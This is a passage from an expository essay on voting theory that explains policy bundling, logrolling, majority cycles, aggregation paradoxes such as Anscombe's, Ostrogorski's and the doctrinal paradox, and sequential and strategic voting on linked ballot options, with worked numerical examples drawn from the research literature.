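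A tax on sugary drinks shows how much those two judgments can differ. Including the tax had no significant effect on whether people supported a package, but it more than doubled the odds that they would leave the package for a single measure. A yes-or-no vote would not have revealed the second effect. The swaps don't establish that voters saw the measures as substitutes, because someone who dislikes the tax would drop it whether or not it interacted with the other measures. Meat taxes also seem to be a liability in a package. TABLE, a food research platform, reports that in an experiment by Fesenfeld and colleagues in China, Germany and the United States, taxes on meat and fish tended to lower support for a package, while stricter farming standards tended to raise it.

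*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested interaction terms in a conjoint analysis of proposals to regulate AI that varied in three features. It found one complementarity, between safety objectives and government authority (*p* = 0.03), and no significant three-way interaction. The complementarity was small compared with the effects of the individual features, and because several terms were tested, one result at that significance level could easily be due to chance. *What kind of energy transition* reports a synergy between climate and welfare policy in a European survey from December 2022. Investment in renewable energy drew more support when the package also included social compensation.

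Even a well-estimated interaction of this kind is not the same as *s*. In the illustration with *m* = 0.2 and no interaction, each option alone raises support from 50% to 57.9%, a gain of 7.9 points. Adding the two gains to 50% predicts 65.8% for the pair, but the formula gives 61.1%. A researcher who analyzed the percentages directly would therefore find a negative interaction of 4.7 points, even though no voter sees one.

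The size of a package may also matter. In *The effects of policy design complexity on public support for climate policy*, Fesenfeld (2022) notes that, according to a growing literature, problems such as climate change typically require complex packages, whose parts complement each other and compensate people who lose out. But Helferich and Tröger cite the same study as a sign that complexity may reduce how much a package's popular parts add to its support.

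### Losses, gains and disliked provisions

Some interactions may come from how people weigh a package, even if its parts have no practical connection. *All or Nothing* (2026) used real ballot measures from the 2022 American midterm elections and randomly varied how the survey asked about them. It found a negativity bias: disliked provisions had extra influence on people's overall judgment. Suppose a voter values one provision at 4 and another at −3. The sum is 1, but if the disliked provision counts double in a package, the package is worth −2 to her and *s* is −3. The bias was strongest on the most complex and least polarized issue.

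A related tendency, loss aversion, could also work in a package's favor. People weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, by a factor of about 2.25 in a common estimate. In *Policy bundling to overcome loss aversion*, Milkman, Mazza and colleagues (2012) proposed pairing bills so that each bill's losses are smaller than the other's gains. In their example, one bill would protect 60,000 acres of forest but eliminate 100 jobs, and the other would open 50,000 acres to logging and create 125 jobs.

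A voter might value a job at 1 and 500 acres at 1, and multiply losses by 2.25. The parkland bill is then worth 120 − 225 = −105 to her, and the logging bill 125 − 225 = −100. If she nets out the package before judging it, it gives 25 more jobs and 10,000 more protected acres, worth 45 to her. Her *s* is 45 + 205 = 250, and she approves the two bills only together.

The researchers randomly showed 168 people in a university laboratory one bill or the combined bill from each of four such pairs (116 people for two of the pairs). The working-paper version, Milkman, Mazza and colleagues (2009), gives the yes votes:

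| Trade-off | Bill 1 | Bill 2 | Both | Bill 1 + Bill 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and forest | 54% | 45% | 83% | 99% |
| Traffic delays and accidents | 58% | 38% | 84% | 96% |
| Blackouts and pollution complaints | 41% | 23% | 66% | 64% |
| Playgrounds and rodents | 37% | 76% | 89% | 113% |

Most of these jumps can occur without any interaction, even though they look like the result of powerful ones. Anyone who values both jobs and forest should welcome a package that adds to both. She should also support the parkland bill alone if a job is worth less than 600 acres to her, and the logging bill alone if it is worth more than 400, so she should support at least one of them. Without loss aversion or any interaction, then, the shares of voters supporting each bill alone should add up to at least 100%. The same reasoning applies to the other trade-offs, and the totals are close to or above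 100% in three of the four.

The blackout pair, the only one that shows joint-only approval, falls well short at 64%. The printed materials for one of its bills give the effect as 12 fewer health complaints in the text but 12 more in the summary table below it. Anyone who believed the table would have thought the bill made both problems worse, which may explain why only 23% supported it.

Milkman and colleagues tested this more directly by asking how many hours participants wanted their legislator to spend working for or against each bill, counting hours of opposition as negative. Participants gave an average of 1 hour to the parkland bill, −31 to the logging bill and 24 to the combined bill. Across the four trade-offs, the combined bills got about 57 hours more than the sum of their parts, a statistically significant difference.

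This comes closer to measuring *s*, but hours may not add up the way values do. Suppose everyone asked for 25 hours in favor of a bill they liked and 25 against one they disliked. With the vote shares for jobs and forest, the separate bills would total −0.5 hours and the combined bill would get 16.5. The gap would be 17 hours even if no one's values interacted. At 80 hours per person, it would be 54 hours, as large as the real one.

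In a second experiment, with 314 people, 31% mentioned losses when explaining their view of the combined bill, compared with 66% for the parkland bill and 56% for the logging bill. This fits the theory, but people would also have less reason to mention losses when the package left them better off on both counts.

There is less evidence about shared budgets, the classic source of substitutes. Pearson-Merkowitz and colleagues randomly varied the cost, number and order of bond issues on hypothetical ballots. Support did not change with the amount of the bond. It should have if voters judged ballots mainly by their total cost, so this is evidence against cost being a strong source of interaction in such votes.

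### How candidates can use linked issues

A candidate's platform is also a package, since voters must choose it as a whole. Lacy and Niou argue that a losing candidate can gain by raising a new issue, provided that some voters have nonseparable preferences over the old and new issues. In their model, two candidates hold fixed positions on an existing issue, perhaps because voters punish flip-flopping. The trailing candidate takes a position on a new issue, and the leader can then take any position on it.

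A small example shows the mechanism. Burke favors a tax rise and Ames opposes it. The three voters value a tax rise and extra school spending as follows:

| Voter | Tax rise alone | School spending alone | Both | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −1 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | +4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

When taxes are the only issue, Ames wins two to one. Burke then promises school spending as well. If Ames opposes the spending, voter 2 compares "both" (1) with "neither" (0) and switches to Burke. If Ames matches the promise, voter 2 compares "both" (1) with spending alone (−1) and still switches. Voter 3 prefers Burke in either case, so Ames has no winning reply.

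If voter 2 opposed the tax rise whatever happened to school spending, Ames could match Burke's promise and reduce the contest to taxes again. That is why Lacy and Niou's argument requires nonseparable preferences, while an interaction alone can be enough to change the result of a yes-or-no vote on a package. The argument also depends on the order of play, because a leader who responds slowly or cannot respond may lose when a rival raises a new issue, even if every voter's preferences are separable.

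On most issues in Lacy and Niou's 2004 survey, people who placed themselves in the middle of the ideological scale were more likely to have nonseparable preferences than those toward the ends. Voters in the middle often decide close elections, so the survey offers some support for the idea that voters with nonseparable preferences can affect the outcome.

Historical cases are harder to interpret. Lacy and Niou point to the Republican party of the 1850s and 1860s, which united voters in the North and West by combining opposition to the spread of slavery with support for roads, railways and other improvements. That coalition could have formed because voters saw the issues as linked, but it could equally have formed because each region cared most about a different plank and put up with the other. The second explanation requires no interaction between the issues in any voter's preferences.

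## How a group can reverse itself when no voter sees any interaction

A group can pass a package and reject each of its parts even if every voter values the package at exactly the sum of its parts. *Some Skepticism About the "Separable Preferences" Approach to the Single Subject Rule* (Hasen and Matsusaka, 2010) gives an example with three voters and two projects. The right half of the table shows the reverse case, in which each option passes alone but the pair fails.

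| Voter | A | B | Both | Mirror: A | Mirror: B | Mirror: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | −1 | 99 | 1 | −100 | −99 |
| 2 | −1 | 100 | 99 | −100 | 1 | −99 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Yes votes | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the original example, the interaction term *s* is zero for every voter. A fails two to one because voters 2 and 3 would each lose a little from it, and B fails in the same way, with voters 1 and 3 opposed. Voters 1 and 2 pass the package because each gains 100 from one option and loses only 1 from the other. In the separate vote on A, voter 2's "no" counts as much as voter 1's "yes", although she barely minds A and he badly wants it.

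The mirror case is the original example, except that both projects already exist and the proposals are to scrap them. Scrapping either one passes two to one, but scrapping both fails. Miller (1992), in *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice*, proves the general rule behind this. If all voters have separable preferences, a majority prefers one outcome to another exactly when it prefers the opposite of the second to the opposite of the first.

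### Coalitions of minorities

Political scientists call a package like the original one a logroll. Minorities that each care a lot about one project form a majority together. In their review *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, Casella and Macé treat such a package as an implicit trade of votes, since each side accepts the other's project in return for its own.

Whether the trade is good for the group depends on the sizes of the gains and losses, which the votes don't show. In the example, each project brings a net gain of 98, so the package is worth 196 to the three voters together. If every −1 were −99, each project would bring a net loss of 98. Voters 1 and 2 would still each gain 1 from the package and pass it, and all three votes would come out as before. Hasen and Matsusaka say they know of no evidence that harmful logrolls are more common than beneficial ones, and they use this to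 argue against a legal test that would bar both.

The mirror case may explain a pattern in American state politics. *On Division of the Question* (Kadane, 1972) lists nine revisions of state constitutions that went to the voters in the late 1960s. Five states put the whole revision to a single vote, and all five revisions failed. The other four split theirs into a total of 37 parts, and 35 passed. Kadane suggests that most voters favored modernizing their constitution but a few strongly objected to each change, so the objectors could defeat a package together even though too few opposed each change to defeat it separately.

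Nine states are not many, though, and no state voted on the same text both ways. The states that used a single package may also have drafted more ambitious revisions. Still, small minorities opposed to different parts can be enough to defeat a package. Hawaii submitted 23 parts. If a different 2.2% of voters had hated each part enough to reject the whole, a single package would have failed even though each part had 97.8% support.

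With only two options, such a reversal is impossible if each has at least 75% support. Without interaction, anyone who rejects the pair must dislike at least one option, and at most 25% + 25% = 50% of voters do.

### Why these reversals imply a majority cycle

Assume that every voter has separable preferences, that nobody is indifferent between outcomes, and that the number of voters is odd. Suppose the group shows joint-only approval. Three majority verdicts follow:

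1. Neither beats A alone, because A fails on its own.
2. A alone beats both. A majority opposes B when A is absent, and since no one's view of B depends on A, the same majority opposes B when A is present.
3. Both beats neither, because the package passes.

These verdicts form a cycle. In the three-voter example, voters 2 and 3 produce the first verdict, voters 1 and 3 the second, and voters 1 and 2 the third. Separate-only approval gives the reverse cycle: passing A alone beats passing neither, passing both beats passing A alone, and passing neither beats passing both. The argument doesn't depend on the size of anyone's *s*, so it also covers voters who see an interaction too weak to make their preferences nonseparable.

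The same reasoning applies to B, so in the example there is no Condorcet winner among the four outcomes. This makes a logroll unstable. As the encyclopedia entry *Logrolling* points out, legislators outside the coalition can propose to drop one project, and everyone except that project's few beneficiaries gains.

Several researchers found the link between logrolling and cycles at about the same time. Bernholz (1973), in *Logrolling, arrow paradox and cyclical majorities*, proved it for two issues with two positions each. Miller, in *Logrolling and The Arrow Paradox*, gives a shorter proof for any number of issues and credits R. E. Park and Joe Oppenheimer with the same basic result earlier. A platform is a choice of position on every issue, and *P*\* is the platform with the majority's position on each. Any other platform has the minority's position on at least one issue, and it loses to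 the platform that switches that position to the majority's. So *P*\* is the only platform that could be unbeaten, and if a coalition of minorities can beat *P*\*, every platform loses to some other.

Miller finds it somewhat ironic that students of American politics treated logrolling as central to how Congress works, but many of them dismissed majority cycles as a mathematical curiosity.

### Dividing the question

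Kadane reached the same point from parliamentary procedure. *Robert's Rules of Order*, a standard American manual for meetings, lets any member demand separate votes on a motion that combines independent resolutions on different subjects. His theorems assume that preferences are separable and that members vote sincerely, without anticipating others' votes or trading their own. For convenience, he also assumes that each member's preferences on an issue have a single peak, which is always true for a yes-or-no question.

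His first theorem is that if some platform beats all the others, that platform is *P*\*. If none does, *P*\* belongs to a cycle whose members beat every platform outside it. This is a modest guarantee, because the cycle can contain every platform.

In the second theorem, the chair automatically divides every amendment into single-issue votes. *P*\* then survives all amendments, no other platform does, and some series of successful amendments leads to *P*\* from any starting motion. In the three-voter example, suppose the motion is to adopt both projects. Amendments to strike B and then A both pass. Restoring both projects would pass as a single vote, but the chair splits it into two votes and each fails, so the group stays at "neither".

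Dividing the question settles the cycle, but nothing ensures that it settles on a good outcome. Kadane imagines three measures, each of which taxes one of three voters a dollar and gives 30 cents to each of the other two. Each measure passes two to one, and with all three in force everyone is 40 cents worse off. The whole group would like to repeal all three, but if the chair divides that amendment, every part of it fails. No member would ask for the division, so the result depends on the chair imposing it. (He suggests that the committee might do best to adjourn.)

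Unanimous regret of this kind can happen only with three or more measures. If a group passes just two, the majorities share at least one voter who voted for both, and with no interaction that voter is glad to have both.

### Vote trading without a cycle

Schwartz (1977), in *Collective Choice, Separation of Issues and Vote Trading*, objected to the claim, made in several papers of the time, that vote trading always implies a voting paradox. He showed that in a very general model, an unbeaten outcome must win if nobody trades votes, but that trading can lead to a very different one. Here is a case with five voters whose values add:

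| Voter | A | B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −1 | 9 |
| 2 | −1 | 10 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| 4 | −10 | 1 | −9 |
| 5 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Each option fails three to two. If voter 1 agrees to vote for B and voter 2 agrees to vote for A, both pass three to two. The two traders gain 9 each, but the other three voters lose. "Neither" still beats every other outcome by majority vote, and there is no cycle.

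The apparent conflict with Bernholz arises from different definitions of a logroll. His result concerns a majority whose members all prefer some other outcome to the issue-by-issue result. Two traders can change the outcome without belonging to such a majority, because they also use the votes of people who like one option but oppose the pair. Those people would vote against a package, which here fails three to two. So if preferences are separable, there must be a cycle when a package passes after its parts have failed, but not necessarily when the parts pass in separate votes with the help of a trade.

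### Testing for nonseparable preferences

The cycle proof gives a test for nonseparable preferences. Some voters must have them if a majority prefers the pair to the status quo, to A alone and to B alone, while the status quo beats each option alone. If every voter's preferences were separable, the majority that opposes B by itself would also oppose adding it to A, so A alone would beat the pair. For separate-only approval, the sign is that each option alone beats both the status quo and the pair. Lang and Xia's town fits this second pattern, because all but one of its voters prefer the pool alone to the pool and the tennis court together.

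The vote counts also put a lower limit on the share of voters with nonseparable preferences. In the earlier bell-curve illustration with a mean of −0.2 and an *s* of 0.6, each option gets 42.1% support alone and 65.5% once the other is in place. At least 23.4% of voters must therefore want the option in one case but not the other. The true share is higher, at about 41%, because some voters change their minds about A and others about B.

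In that model, with the same *s* for everyone, the test would detect every joint-only reversal. The pair passes only if *s* is greater than −2*m*, and it beats each option alone whenever *s* is greater than −*m*, which is a lower threshold when *m* is negative.

However, a cycle does not show that interactions are absent. For example, a group could consist of the original three voters, a second copy of voter 3, and the prison voter, who values A at −5, B at −2 and both at 3. Each option alone gets one vote out of five. The pair passes three to two, and A alone and B alone each beat the pair three to two. These outcomes are the same as in the original example, including the cycle. But here the pair passes only because of the prison voter's interaction. If his values simply added, he would value the pair at −7 and it would fail.

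The vote totals show that one voter's preferences are not separable, although the winners alone do not. B gets one vote when A is absent and two when A is present, and these totals would match if every voter had separable preferences. But matching totals do not prove separability, because people who change their minds in opposite directions can cancel out. Miller notes that a group's majority preferences can look separable when some of its members' preferences are not.

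Ordinary elections rarely provide the data for this. They may show how A did alone and how A and B did together, but they rarely show whether voters would add B to A.

### Three related paradoxes

Anscombe's paradox, which Elizabeth Anscombe described in 1976, does not require differences in how strongly people feel. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*, illustrate it with five voters and three issues. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each want a different one of the three measures and oppose the other two, while voters 4 and 5 want all three. Each measure passes three to two. But voters 1, 2 and 3, a majority, each disagree with two of the three results, so they would rather have all three measures fail than all three pass.

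In Ostrogorski's paradox, the same five people choose between two parties, one that supports all three measures and one that opposes them all. Each person votes for the party they agree with on more measures. The opposing party wins three to two, although a majority disagrees with it on every measure. Baharav and colleagues use the name more broadly, for any case in which the issue-by-issue majority outcome loses to some other combination.

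The doctrinal paradox, or discursive dilemma, comes from courts and committees that must judge whether propositions are true. Three judges consider *p* (there was a contract), *q* (the defendant broke it), and "*p* and *q*" (the defendant is liable). The first judge accepts only *p*, the second accepts only *q*, and the third accepts both. A majority accepts *p* and a majority accepts *q*, but only one judge accepts "*p* and *q*".

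| Case | Majority on the parts | Majority on the whole | How each person judges the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasen and Matsusaka's example | No to both | Yes | Adds up her values |
| Its mirror | Yes to both | No | Adds up her values |
| Anscombe | Yes to all three | No | Counts the issues |
| Ostrogorski | Against the rival on all three | For the rival | Counts the issues |
| Doctrinal | Yes to *p* and to *q* | No to "*p* and *q*" | Follows logic |

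The judges give the same answers as the three voters in the mirror case, but for a different reason. A voter who likes A and dislikes B could still approve the pair if she disliked B less, whereas a judge who rejects *q* has to reject "*p* and *q*", even if she found the question close. Consistent judges also can't produce joint-only approval with "and", because anyone who accepts "*p* and *q*" accepts both parts. They can produce it with "or". If one judge accepts only *p*, another only *q* and the third neither, majorities reject each proposition but accept "*p* or *q*".

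*Two aggregation paradoxes in social decision making* (Pigozzi 2005) contrasts the discursive dilemma, where the collective result is logically inconsistent, with Ostrogorski's paradox, where the result changes with the level at which the group adds up its votes. A court that finds a contract and a breach but denies liability has contradicted itself. There is no such contradiction when a city votes down each of two projects, even if it would have passed them as a package. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2004) likewise describes the general impossibility theorem behind the doctrinal paradox as related, but not identical, to Arrow's theorem, which generalizes majority cycles.

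A court still needs a verdict. Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2011), in *The Condorcet set*, propose considering every consistent set of answers unless another consistent set agrees with the majority on all the same propositions and at least one more. For the three judges there are three such sets: accept everything, accept only *p*, or accept only *q*. Rejecting everything is not among them, because accepting only *p* matches the majority's "no" on liability and also its "yes" on *p*.

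They prove that these are exactly the results a group can reach by voting on the propositions one at a time and letting earlier decisions settle later ones where logic requires it. Whoever sets the order can therefore decide the case. If the judges vote on *p* and *q* first, the defendant is liable. If they vote on *p* and then on liability, the defendant is not liable, and the judges have to reject *q* despite the majority for it.

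### What separate counts leave out

Saari and Sieberg (2001), in *The Sum of the Parts Can Violate the Whole*, trace such reversals to lost information. Separate tallies show how many people voted yes on each question, but not which yes votes came from the same person. Many electorates produce the same tallies, and the rule must give them all the same result.

In the original three-voter example, A and B each get one yes vote, and there are nine ways to assign those two votes to three people. In three of the nine, the same person cast both, so the other two oppose both projects and the pair is sure to fail. In the other six, two people each want a different project, and the pair passes only if both care more about the project they want than the one they don't. If each independently has a 50% chance of feeling that way, the pair passes in a quarter of those six cases, or one-sixth of the total.

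By this count, rejecting both projects is the right guess about the pair in five cases out of six. Hasen and Matsusaka's voters are the sixth case. The tallies are the same in all six, so a group can't use them to tell when the guess is wrong.

Keeping each voter's ballot whole would recover some of the missing information. In Anscombe's example, it would show that three of the five voters are on the losing side of two issues. Whole ballots would also reveal the paradox of multiple elections, in which the winning combination is one that few or no voters chose. But they would not be enough for the three-voter example, because they would show that voter 1 wants A and not B, but not which she cares about more.

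### When voters weigh the issues differently

With two options and no interaction, a reversal requires voters to disagree about which option matters more. If everyone cares more about A, each voter's view of the pair matches her view of A, so the pair passes exactly when A does. Anscombe's example shows that with three or more options, a reversal can happen even when everyone gives them equal weight.

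Baharav and colleagues examine how much the two kinds of majority can differ. In their model, each voter divides a total weight of 1 among the issues and prefers whichever combination agrees with her on more of that weight. If all voters use the same weights, some combination always both at least ties with its opposite in a majority vote and agrees with the issue-by-issue majority on more than half the weight.

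That guarantee disappears when voters have their own weights, even if the electorate has only two different sets of weights. Here the researchers count each issue's majority by weight rather than by heads. In an example based on one of their constructions, 10 voters want a yes on the first of two issues and give it a weight of 0.88, while 11 voters want a no and give it about 0.73. By weight, yes wins 8.8 to 8. But all 21 voters care mainly about the first issue, so any combination with a yes on it loses 11 to 10. The first issue carries 80% of the average weight, so every combination that can win a majority vote disagrees with the weighted result on issues carrying at least 80% of that weight. As one issue comes to dominate, the disagreement can approach 100%. If every issue carries only a small share of the average weight, the disagreement can't go far above 50%.

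Counting by weight also distinguishes the two kinds of logroll in this section, because in this example it removes the reversal only when the package benefits the group. With the original values, voter 1 puts 99% of her weight on A, voter 2 puts 1% on it and voter 3 puts 50%. The weighted vote on A is 0.99 for and 0.51 against, so A passes. B passes too, and the separate results match the result for the package. When the losses are 99 instead of 1, the package harms the group, and the weighted vote on A is about 0.50 for and 1.00 against. Both projects then fail by weight, while the package still passes by head count.

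Baharav and colleagues also extend a known safeguard, the rule of three-fourths. If the weighted majorities average at least 75% across the issues, with heavier issues counting for more, the issue-by-issue result cannot lose to its opposite. Hawaii's hypothetical package fails this condition despite 97.8% support for every part, because just over half the voters put nearly all their weight on the one part they oppose.

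Checking an electorate for reversals can be very hard. Even with equal weights and an odd number of voters, deciding whether any combination is a Condorcet winner is co-NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case. Baharav and colleagues see a benefit in this, because an opponent of the issue-by-issue result may struggle to find a combination that beats it. With *t* issues there are 2*ᵗ* combinations, or more than eight million for Hawaii's 23 parts. With two options there are only four combinations, and a group that knows its members' rankings can compare them all by hand.

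## What goes wrong when linked options are voted on separately

In separate votes, each voter answers yes or no to each option instead of submitting a ranking. If her view of A depends on B, she has to guess whether B will pass before she can answer on A. The result depends heavily on how voters make that guess.

### Voting for a favorite outcome

The simplest assumption is that each voter picks her favorite combination and votes on each option accordingly. *Voting in Combinatorial Domains* (Endriss, 2023), a set of lecture slides, gives an example with 13 voters and three options. "YNN" means yes to the first option and no to the other two.

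| Ballot | Voters |
|---|---|
| YNN | 3 |
| NYN | 3 |
| NNY | 3 |
| YYN, YNY, NYY, YYY | 1 each |
| NNN | 0 |

Each option gets six yes votes and seven no votes, so all three fail, although nobody voted against all three. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) named the problem in *The paradox of multiple elections* and found a real case among ballots cast in Los Angeles in 1990. A combination that nobody chose can win only when there are at least three options, because with two, at least one voter is always in the majority on both.

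The ballots don't show whether the result is bad. The nine voters who wanted a single option might each care more about keeping out either of the others than about getting their own choice. All nine would then rank NNN second, which would make it a decent compromise. But if the options are three ways of dealing with an emergency, all 13 voters might rank NNN last.

Lacy and Niou showed that separate majority votes can choose the outcome that every voter ranks last. *Trouble in Direct Democracy* illustrates this with three roommates who vote on buying a grill, a foosball table and faster internet. Each of them likes all three purchases but thinks they can't afford everything. Suppose that Dave most wants the grill and the table, Mike the table and the internet, and Pete the grill and the internet, and that all three roommates rank buying everything last. Each purchase gets two yes votes, so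 they buy everything. The same thing happens if a thousand people share each roommate's views. Lacy and Niou also report a real example of a paradox of this general kind, from voting on the internet.

When two options are voted on separately, at least one voter gets her favorite outcome, but everyone else may get their least favorite. In Lang and Xia's example, a town approves both a pool and a tennis court, although all but one voter rank having both last.

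When voters have separable preferences, fewer than half of them can rank the result of separate votes last. A voter with such preferences ranks the result last only if she was on the losing side of every question, and the losing side of any question is a minority.

Voters may not vote for their favorite combination, though. Lang and Xia (2009), in *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains*, describe a voter who would most like A, B and C all to pass, but who wants A to fail unless both others pass. She would have to be very optimistic about B and C passing to vote yes on A.

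### Why a tie on one option is evidence about the other

A more careful voter would consider how likely B is to pass. If that probability is α, she should vote yes on A when its expected value to her is positive:

*v*(A) + α*s* > 0

For the bond voter, *v*(A) is 4 and *s* is −9, so she should vote yes on the first bond issue if the second has less than a 4/9 chance of passing.

But α has to be B's chance of passing when the other votes on A are tied, rather than the ordinary forecast for B, because her vote on A makes a difference only in a tie. Ahn and Oliveros call this the political exposure problem, after a similar problem in auctions. A bidder who wants two items only as a pair must bid in both auctions, and so risks winning only one. To judge that risk, she needs to know her chance of winning the second auction given that she has won the first.

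They derive a simple test for large electorates. When A is tied, half of the voters support it and half oppose it, so B's expected support is the plain average of its support in those two groups. Suppose 70% of voters support A, and 70% of A's supporters and 20% of A's opponents support B. Overall, B gets 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 20% = 55% and passes. If A were tied, B would get about (70% + 20%) / 2 = 45% and fail.

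The same question arises with California's 2006 transportation measures. A voter who wanted either measure but not both might have seen that Proposition 1B was ahead and therefore voted no on 1A. With the invented figures above, that would be a mistake, because her vote could change whether 1A passes only if 1B fails. She should vote yes on 1A to get at least one measure.

### How a large majority for both can end with neither

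Ahn and Oliveros give an example with three types of voter in which this reasoning leads to a terrible result. The shares below are illustrative, δ is a small positive number, and the values are not measured relative to the status quo.

| Voter | Share | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants both | 98% | δ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wants neither | 1% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wants A alone | 1% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

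The two small groups have easy choices. Those who want neither vote no on both options, and those who want A alone vote yes on A and no on B. The large group strongly wants to pass both, but slightly prefers passing neither to passing just one.

It seems obvious that the large group should vote yes on both. Suppose its members plan to do so, and one of them thinks it through:

1. Everyone who votes for B also votes for A, and the voters who want A alone add to A's total. B therefore gets fewer votes than A, so if A is tied, B has lost.
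2. If her vote decides A, she is choosing between A alone, worth 0 to her, and neither, worth δ. She should vote no on A, and so should everyone else in the large group.
3. Once they all do, the only people voting for A are those who want A alone, and they all vote against B. If B is tied, half of the other voters oppose it, and A would need the support of every one of them just to tie. A has almost certainly lost.
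4. If her vote decides B, she is therefore choosing between B alone, worth 0, and neither, worth δ. She should vote no on B as well.

The large group votes no on both options, so both fail. Ahn and Oliveros show that this is the only equilibrium in a large electorate once they exclude strategies that are never better and sometimes worse than another. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that no voter would want to depart from on her own. If δ were exactly zero, voting yes on both could never hurt the large group, and both options would pass.

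The first step assumes that at least one voter wants A alone. If no one did, a tie on A would also mean a tie on B, and a voter who said yes to both would pass both. With 1,001 voters and the shares above, a tie on A has about a 0.6% chance of being this kind of tie. That is enough for the original plan to still work if δ is below about 0.006. With 10,001 voters, the chance is practically zero.

The argument also requires voters to base their decisions on the possibility of a tie, but with 1,001 voters, the chance of a tie on A under the original plan is less than 1 in 10⁷⁰⁰. Voters who ignored ties and expected both options to pass would vote yes on both, and both would pass. Ahn and Oliveros acknowledge that other assumptions about voters' sophistication could lead to different predictions. Their example is a poor forecast of a real referendum, but it shows that strategic voting can't be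 relied on to fix the problems of separate ballots and can create new ones.

### What strategic voters can produce

Ahn and Oliveros prove that an equilibrium exists if every possible pattern of values has some chance of occurring. Under that condition, voting for one's favorite outcome is never an equilibrium, because the best vote depends on how much a voter values each outcome as well as on how she ranks them. If every voter sees the options as complements, there is also an equilibrium in which voters who care more about passing options vote for more of them, which makes ballots easier to interpret. For example, if everyone preferred one party to control every office, people who voted for more Republicans would be further to the right. If some voters instead wanted a balance between the parties, a split ballot could come from a centrist or from someone who wanted divided government.

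When preferences are separable, anyone who knows how views are distributed in a large electorate can predict the result, unless voters are evenly split. With linked options, the result can be uncertain even then. Ahn and Oliveros describe an electorate in which four rankings are each held by just under a quarter of voters:

- both, A alone, neither, B alone
- A alone, neither, B alone, both
- neither, B alone, both, A alone
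- B alone, both, A alone, neither

Suppose everyone is sure that B will pass. About three-quarters of voters prefer B alone to both, so A fails. Once voters expect A to fail, three-quarters prefer neither to B alone, so B fails too. But if they expect B to fail, three-quarters want A, and if they expect A to pass, three-quarters want B. So no confident prediction about either option can hold. Ahn and Oliveros prove that in an electorate like this, each option's chance of passing stays well away from both 0 and 1, however many people vote.

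A Condorcet winner can also lose, as "both" does in the example with the 98% majority. Ahn and Oliveros show that, with two options, a Condorcet winner is certain to win a large election if voters all see the options as complements or all see them as substitutes, and if the majority's view of each option does not depend on whether the other passes. The example violates both conditions, because the voters who want A alone see the options as substitutes, and the majority wants each option only if the other passes.

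### Voting on one option at a time

The main remedy is to vote on the options in sequence and announce each result before the next vote. Lang and Xia's smallest version of the town has five voters:

| Voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | pool, court, neither, both |
| 3 and 4 | court, pool, neither, both |
| 5 | both, pool, court, neither |

If they vote on both facilities at once, and each voter supports whatever her favorite outcome includes, both pass three to two. If they vote on the pool first, it still passes three to two. Everyone then knows the town will have a pool, and only voter 5 still wants a court as well, so the court fails four to one. The town gets the pool alone, which everyone ranks first or second.

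Lacy and Niou proved that sequential voting on yes-or-no options never chooses a Condorcet loser, an outcome that loses to every other by majority vote. Endriss gives a short proof. By the last vote, only two complete outcomes are left, and the winner must beat the other by majority vote. For the same reason, the result can't be everyone's last choice.

This guarantee is weak when there are many options, because the result only has to beat one other outcome. Lang and Xia show how little that may mean with three options and 2*M* + 1 voters:

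- *M* voters most want A and B without C, and rank passing all three last.
- *M* voters most want A and C without B, and rank passing all three second to last, just above A and B without C.
- One voter would prefer any outcome without A to any outcome with it. If A passes, she wants B and C to pass too.

Suppose a group votes on proposals A, B and C in turn, and each voter always votes to keep their favorite remaining outcome possible. A passes with all but one vote, and B and C each pass by one vote. Yet every voter would have preferred any of the four outcomes without A to passing all three. The voters who supported A fell into two groups, each hoping for a combination that the later votes ruled out.

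Voting in sequence works much better if the options can be ordered so that each voter's view of an option depends only on those before it. In Lang and Xia's example, a group choosing a meal should choose the main course first, because its members may want red wine with meat and white wine otherwise. Likewise, the city considering a sports team and a stadium should vote on the team first, since the stadium is useful only if the team comes. No order works for the pool and the court, because four of the five voters need to know the result for each before deciding on the other.

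Lacy and Niou argue that sequential voting suits legislatures better than referendums, because legislators can meet repeatedly while voters usually get a single ballot. Legislators can also trade votes, which Lacy and Niou show is another way to avoid Condorcet losers and outcomes that everyone ranks last. They conclude that referendums bring more people into decisions but lower the quality of participation.

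### Order and strategy in sequential votes

Voters who know each other's preferences can look ahead. Xia, Conitzer and Lang (2011), in *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue Domains and Multiple-Election Paradoxes*, show what this can do with another pool and court:

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | both, court, pool, neither |
| 2 | pool, both, court, neither |
| 3 | court, neither, pool, both |

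If they vote on the pool first and vote honestly, voters 1 and 2 pass it. Voters 2 and 3 then reject the court, so only the pool passes.

Voter 1 can predict that the court will fail if the pool passes, and that all three will vote for the court if the pool fails. She prefers the court alone to the pool alone, so she votes against the pool, even though she wants it whether or not there is a court. The pool fails and the court passes.

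If they vote on the court first, passing it would lead to both facilities, and rejecting it would lead to the pool alone. Voters 2 and 3 prefer the pool alone, so they reject the court. In either order, strategic voters reject the first facility and build the second.

The order matters this much only because the group has a majority cycle: it prefers the court to the pool, the pool to building both, and building both to the court. As Xia and colleagues point out, strategic sequential voting works like a knockout tournament between outcomes. A Condorcet winner would win every match, so it would win in any order, but it can lose if people vote honestly in sequence.

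Without a Condorcet winner, the outcome can depend heavily on the order in which the options are voted on. Three options can be voted on in six orders, and Xia and colleagues construct a case in which each order leads to a different outcome. They also show that with four or more options, some electorates can produce every possible outcome, depending on the order.

They also measure how bad the result can get. For each kind of preference, they look for the electorate that is least happy with the winner and record the best place that any voter gives it. With ten options there are 1,024 outcomes, and their formulas give these places, counted from the bottom:

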